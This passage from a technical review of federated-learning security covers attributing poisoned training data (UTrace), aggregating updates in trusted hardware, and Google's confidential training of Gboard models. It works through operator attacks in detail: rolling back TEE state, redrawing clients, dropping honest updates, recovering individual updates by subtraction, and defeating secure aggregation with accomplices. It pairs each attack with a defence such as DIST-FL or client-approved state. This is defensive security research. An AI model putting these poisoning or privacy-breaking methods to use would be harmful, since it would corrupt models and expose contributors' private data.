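A newer system, *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), looks for the contributor responsible only after the model has made a suspicious mistake. Contributors split their data into secret shares, which several servers use to train the model without any of them seeing the data. After a mistake, the servers compute how strongly each training example pushed the model towards it. They combine the results for each contributor's most relevant examples into one score, so the investigation reveals no individual records.

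A simpler test than UTrace is to remove one contributor's data at a time and see whether the mistake disappears. Rose and colleagues show that this fails when two accomplices hold the same poisoned examples, because removing either one's data changes nothing. UTrace scores the accomplices separately and can flag both. It can't undo the harm, and it assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the servers.

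### Aggregation inside a TEE

A TEE resolves the conflict more directly. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the agreed program can read them, the program applies whatever robust rule the operator chooses, and the operator sees only the resulting model. This is also much faster than having several servers compute on secret shares. In *DIST-FL*, Wu and colleagues report that training with a single TEE reached 84% accuracy in about 20 minutes, while the cryptographic version had reached only 39% after 35 minutes.

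However, one broken TEE exposes every update. In *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (2021), Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues reduce this risk by cutting each update into fragments, shuffling the parameters and sending the fragments to different TEEs. This works for averages and medians, which treat each parameter separately. Cheng and colleagues say the method also supports Krum without changes, but that seems wrong. Krum compares whole updates, so two TEEs that each see half of the parameters might select different clients.

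*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google service that combines both kinds of protection. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and a program inside a TEE adds up the messages without decrypting them. Google uses the service to measure how well Android's safety features work, not to train models. The extra protection brings back the original conflict, because the program can't take the median of values it never decrypts.

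### What Google has deployed for training

Google set out its broader design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). One motive was that a provider can defeat cryptographic secure aggregation with fake clients. If it knows all the fake clients' messages, it can subtract them from the total and isolate one person's contribution.

In October 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* reported that Google was using such a system in production to study how people use generative AI. Two months later, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described analytics as the main production use and training as a promising next step. By September 2026, Google was training models for Gboard this way, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

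In the new system, the phones no longer train:

1. A phone checks that a public log lists the programs that may process its data.
2. It encrypts its training examples and uploads them once.
3. A key service, which itself runs in a group of TEEs, gives the decryption key only to TEEs running a listed program.
4. Those TEEs train the model and add noise, so that the released model reveals little about any one person.

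Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because they define the term by whether clients control how their data is used, not by where the training happens.

For a Japanese language model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days. The new one collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a trial with 3.5 million phones per group, people typed about as well with the new English model as with the previous one, although the new model's limit on privacy loss was three times as strict. So far, Google has used the new system to train models of up to 10 million parameters, which is very small for a language model.

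Daly and colleagues write about privacy, but their design also restricts poisoning. A corrupted phone submits its examples before training starts and never computes an update, so it can't send an arbitrary update, react to the model, or train ten times and choose the best result. Attestation on the phones was meant to impose similar limits, but this design doesn't require trusting the phones' hardware. The training method also shortens large contributions to a fixed length, as norm bounding does. Data poisoning remains possible, and the operator can't read the uploads to look for it.

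### Restoring an old state

A TEE loses its memory when the power goes off. To survive a crash, it has to save its state on an ordinary disk, encrypted and protected against changes. The protection shows that a saved state is genuine but not that it is the latest one, so the operator can restart the TEE from an older copy.

The operator can then select a new set of clients, or leave out one client's update and average the rest. Suppose the average of 50 updates to a parameter is 0.100, and the average of the 49 left after removing one client is 0.098. The removed client must have sent 50 × 0.100 − 49 × 0.098 = 0.198. Wu and colleagues point out that one re-run per client exposes every update in the round.

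Krum also leaks updates, because its result is always a single client's update. The operator can re-run the round, leaving out clients one by one until the result changes, which suggests whose update it was. The operator can then remove that client and repeat the search. Wu and colleagues put the maximum number of re-runs for 50 clients at 49!, a 63-digit number. But each search takes at most as many re-runs as there are clients left, so their procedure needs only about 1,225 in total.

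The operator can also keep re-running until it gets a model it likes. There are about ten billion ways to leave out ten of 50 updates, and the operator could test many of the resulting models on a particular loan application. If it can repeat the whole training, it doesn't need any corrupted clients. It can wait for an outcome that occurs in 5% of honest runs, which takes 20 runs on average, and keep that run. Mahloujifar and colleagues' bound guarantees only a 6.7% chance of the same outcome to an attacker who controls 10% of the data and can only simulate the rest of training.

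### Experiments with manipulated selection

Wu and colleagues illustrated the danger using only honest clients. In one example, the server picked 50 of 100 clients to train a digit classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the operator let only 30, 20 or 10 of their updates through. The model got worse as fewer updates got through. In another, 30 of 100 clients held CIFAR-10 photos of trucks, and the model became bad at recognizing trucks when the operator excluded 25 of those clients from every round.

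The operator can search for the clients who have the truck photos by leaving out one group, seeing what the model gets wrong, then restoring the old state and trying another group.

Wu and colleagues then compared a single TEE with DIST-FL, their own system. The table shows accuracy under each attack. For the attack that excludes clients, accuracy is measured only on the kind of image the operator tried to suppress.

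| Attack and dataset | Single TEE | DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer updates, CIFAR-10 | 72% | 86.6% |
| Fewer updates, FEMNIST | 74.0% | 82.4% |
| Excluded clients, CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 84.0% |
| Excluded clients, FEMNIST | 15.2% | 81.6% |

The large losses from excluded clients are plausible, since a model can't learn from data it is hardly ever trained on. The losses from fewer updates are more surprising, because the operator discarded honest updates at random, keeping 20 of 50, and all clients held similar data, so the average should have changed little.

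Some details of the experiment are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues say they measured accuracy after 30 rounds, but the 86.6% is the same accuracy they report elsewhere for 1,000 rounds. They also describe FEMNIST's handwritten characters as pictures of clothing. The attacks clearly can work, but the exact figures are unreliable.

### When the operator works with corrupted clients

Repeated draws are more dangerous if the operator has accomplices among the clients. Suppose 10% of a large population is corrupted and the server picks 50 clients at random. A round then includes five corrupted clients on average, and about 2.5% of draws include ten or more. The operator needs about 40 draws to double the adversary's share of a round. The draws take little computation because no client has to train until the operator accepts one.

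Redrawing soon becomes impractical, though. Getting 15 corrupted clients would take about 13,500 draws, and getting a majority about nine trillion. Leaving out honest updates is far more effective if the program accepts a small number of updates, and the table assumes it needs only 20.

| What the operator does | Corrupted updates | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Draws once | 5 of 50 | 10% |
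| Draws about 40 times | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Draws once, leaves out 30 honest updates | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Does both | 10 of 20 | 50% |

When half of the updates are corrupted, no robust rule can offer a guarantee.

Redrawing matters even more when corrupted clients are rare. At a corrupted share of 0.01%, an operator who redraws about 200 times per round can include a corrupted client in every round, which raises the adversary's share of each round to 2%.

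Extra accomplices can also break secure aggregation itself. In the standard protocol, each client hides its update under two kinds of mask and gives the other clients pieces of the keys to both. If a client drops out, the others help the server remove one kind of mask, and if it stays, they help remove the other. A dishonest server can seek help removing both by telling half of the honest clients that a victim has dropped out and the other half that it hasn't.

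*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that if a round has s clients, t of whom must cooperate to recover a key, the server can do this with 2t − s accomplices. For s = 50 and t = 30, it needs ten. Each half of the 40 honest clients then supplies 20 pieces, and the accomplices add ten to each half, enough to reach the required 30. The operator can get ten accomplices from about 40 draws.

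### A ledger and proof of input

DIST-FL prevents rollback by spreading the server's job over several machines with TEEs, of which more than half must be honest. The machines keep a shared ledger to which they can add entries but from which they can't remove any. In each round, one machine acts as leader:

1. All machines use a random number from the ledger to pick the same clients.
2. The clients train and send in their encrypted updates.
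3. The leader circulates a list of the updates it has received, and the other machines send it any that are missing.
4. Once a majority of the machines has confirmed the list, the leader's TEE combines the updates.
5. The leader records the new model and the random number for the next round in the ledger, and only then can anyone use them.

An operator who restores an old state can't get a different draw, because the ledger already contains the random number. The confirmations in step 4, which Wu and colleagues call Proof-of-Input, keep the leader from dropping honest updates. Any majority includes at least one honest machine, which will supply the updates it has received.

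Wu and colleagues tested DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines in three data centres, with up to 3,400 clients and at most 50 in a round. It took about 39 minutes to reach 84% accuracy, nearly twice as long as a single TEE. The paper's claim that DIST-FL matches a single TEE's performance therefore holds for accuracy but not for speed. The claimed sixfold gain in throughput is relative to heavier alternatives, such as copying every client's update into the ledger. With a 13 MB model, copying every update made a round take 142 seconds, about seven times as long as with DIST-FL and about 14 times as long as with a single TEE.

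In a test with nine machines, training continued when four of them crashed. Training paused for about a second when the leader crashed, and stopped when eight machines crashed.

Wu and colleagues also suggest ways to speed up the system, but these weaken its protection. If the leader doesn't wait for missing updates, it can again leave some out. If the machines verify only at the end of training, the operator can spy on updates until then.

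Google's key service does a similar job to the ledger. It records the state of each training run, and a TEE can release a model only if it updates that record in the same step. In Daly and colleagues' example, a program runs 1,000 rounds, saves its state after each one and releases a model every ten. If it crashes in round 206, it may restart from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. The operator can make the program repeat a few rounds, but has no results to choose between because none of those rounds had released a model.

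The operator can see which uploads each round uses, although not what they contain. If a program drew new clients for every round, the operator could stop and restart it after an unfavourable draw, before it released anything. Google's training program follows a schedule that uses all uploads about equally often, so redrawing could change when a corrupted phone's data are used but would barely change how often.

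It is harder to stop the operator from withholding some clients' data. Wu and colleagues judge that Google's 2024 design stops the operator from replaying aggregation but not from biasing the selection of clients, because the operator can still keep some clients' data from reaching the TEE. Daly and colleagues' safeguards protect the privacy of the uploads but don't prove that the operator passed all of them on.

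### Letting clients check the server

Clients can also make the draw themselves. In Lotto, each client computes a random number from its own secret key and the round number, and takes part only if the result is below a threshold. The client also produces a proof that the other participants can check, so a corrupted client can't join unless its number is low enough, even if the server invites it.

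The number of volunteers varies, so Lotto sets its threshold to draw about 30% more than it needs, and the server then discards the surplus at random. A dishonest server could discard only honest clients. If 10% of clients are corrupted and the server needs 50 clients, it would get 65 volunteers on average, 6.5 of them corrupted, and could raise the corrupted share to about 13%. Clients refuse to take part if the server announces too small a population, because that would raise the threshold and give the server more volunteers to discard. Lotto's checks make each round less than 10% longer.

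The same round number always produces the same draw, and clients reject numbers the server has used before. The server could apparently still abandon a bad draw and announce the next number, so clients would also need to limit how many rounds it may abandon.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) uses clients to guard against rollback. It studies a method in which the noise that protects privacy in one round depends on the noise in earlier rounds, as in Google's training. An operator could run the same round twice, once with a victim and once with accomplices who all send zeros. The noise is the same both times, so subtracting one result from the other reveals the victim's contribution.

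The obvious fixes have drawbacks. A TEE that never saves its state can't be rolled back, but a crash destroys the training run, and clients can't tell whether a reported crash was real. A separate chip could count the rounds, but an operator might secretly connect the TEE to a chip in another machine. A group of TEEs can keep the record, but training can't continue if most of them crash, as in Wu and colleagues' test.

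In Takagi and Hasegawa's system, a single TEE loads the saved state at the start of each round, and randomly chosen clients must approve it before the TEE combines any updates. An old state is accepted only if the chosen clients happen to be colluding with the operator. Takagi and Hasegawa give a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ as an example. For comparison, if 10% of clients are corrupted, eight clients picked at random will all be corrupted with that probability. Each client does only a small, constant amount of extra work.

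The designs differ in whom they still have to trust:

| Design | Protection against re-running | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Ghodsi and colleagues | None | The server to follow the protocol |
| Daly and colleagues | The key service records each release | The TEEs, and the operator to pass on all uploads |
| Wu and colleagues | A shared ledger and confirmed lists of updates | The TEEs, a majority of the servers and a check of clients' identities |
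| Takagi and Hasegawa | Random clients approve each saved state | One TEE, and a registry that limits the share of corrupted clients |
| Jiang and colleagues | Clients draw lots with their own keys | The registry that issues the keys |

The registry matters because an operator who can add fake clients raises the corrupted share of the population, and a fair draw will then select corrupted clients in the same proportion on average.

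The three designs that use TEEs also assume that the hardware holds, which attacks such as *DDRop* call into doubt.

DIST-FL would suit a consortium of hospitals, because each hospital could run one of the servers and no single member would control a majority. On a phone platform, one company would probably run all the servers, so requiring an honest majority among them would add little protection. Checks by randomly chosen phones make more sense there, as long as the company can't register millions of phones of its own.
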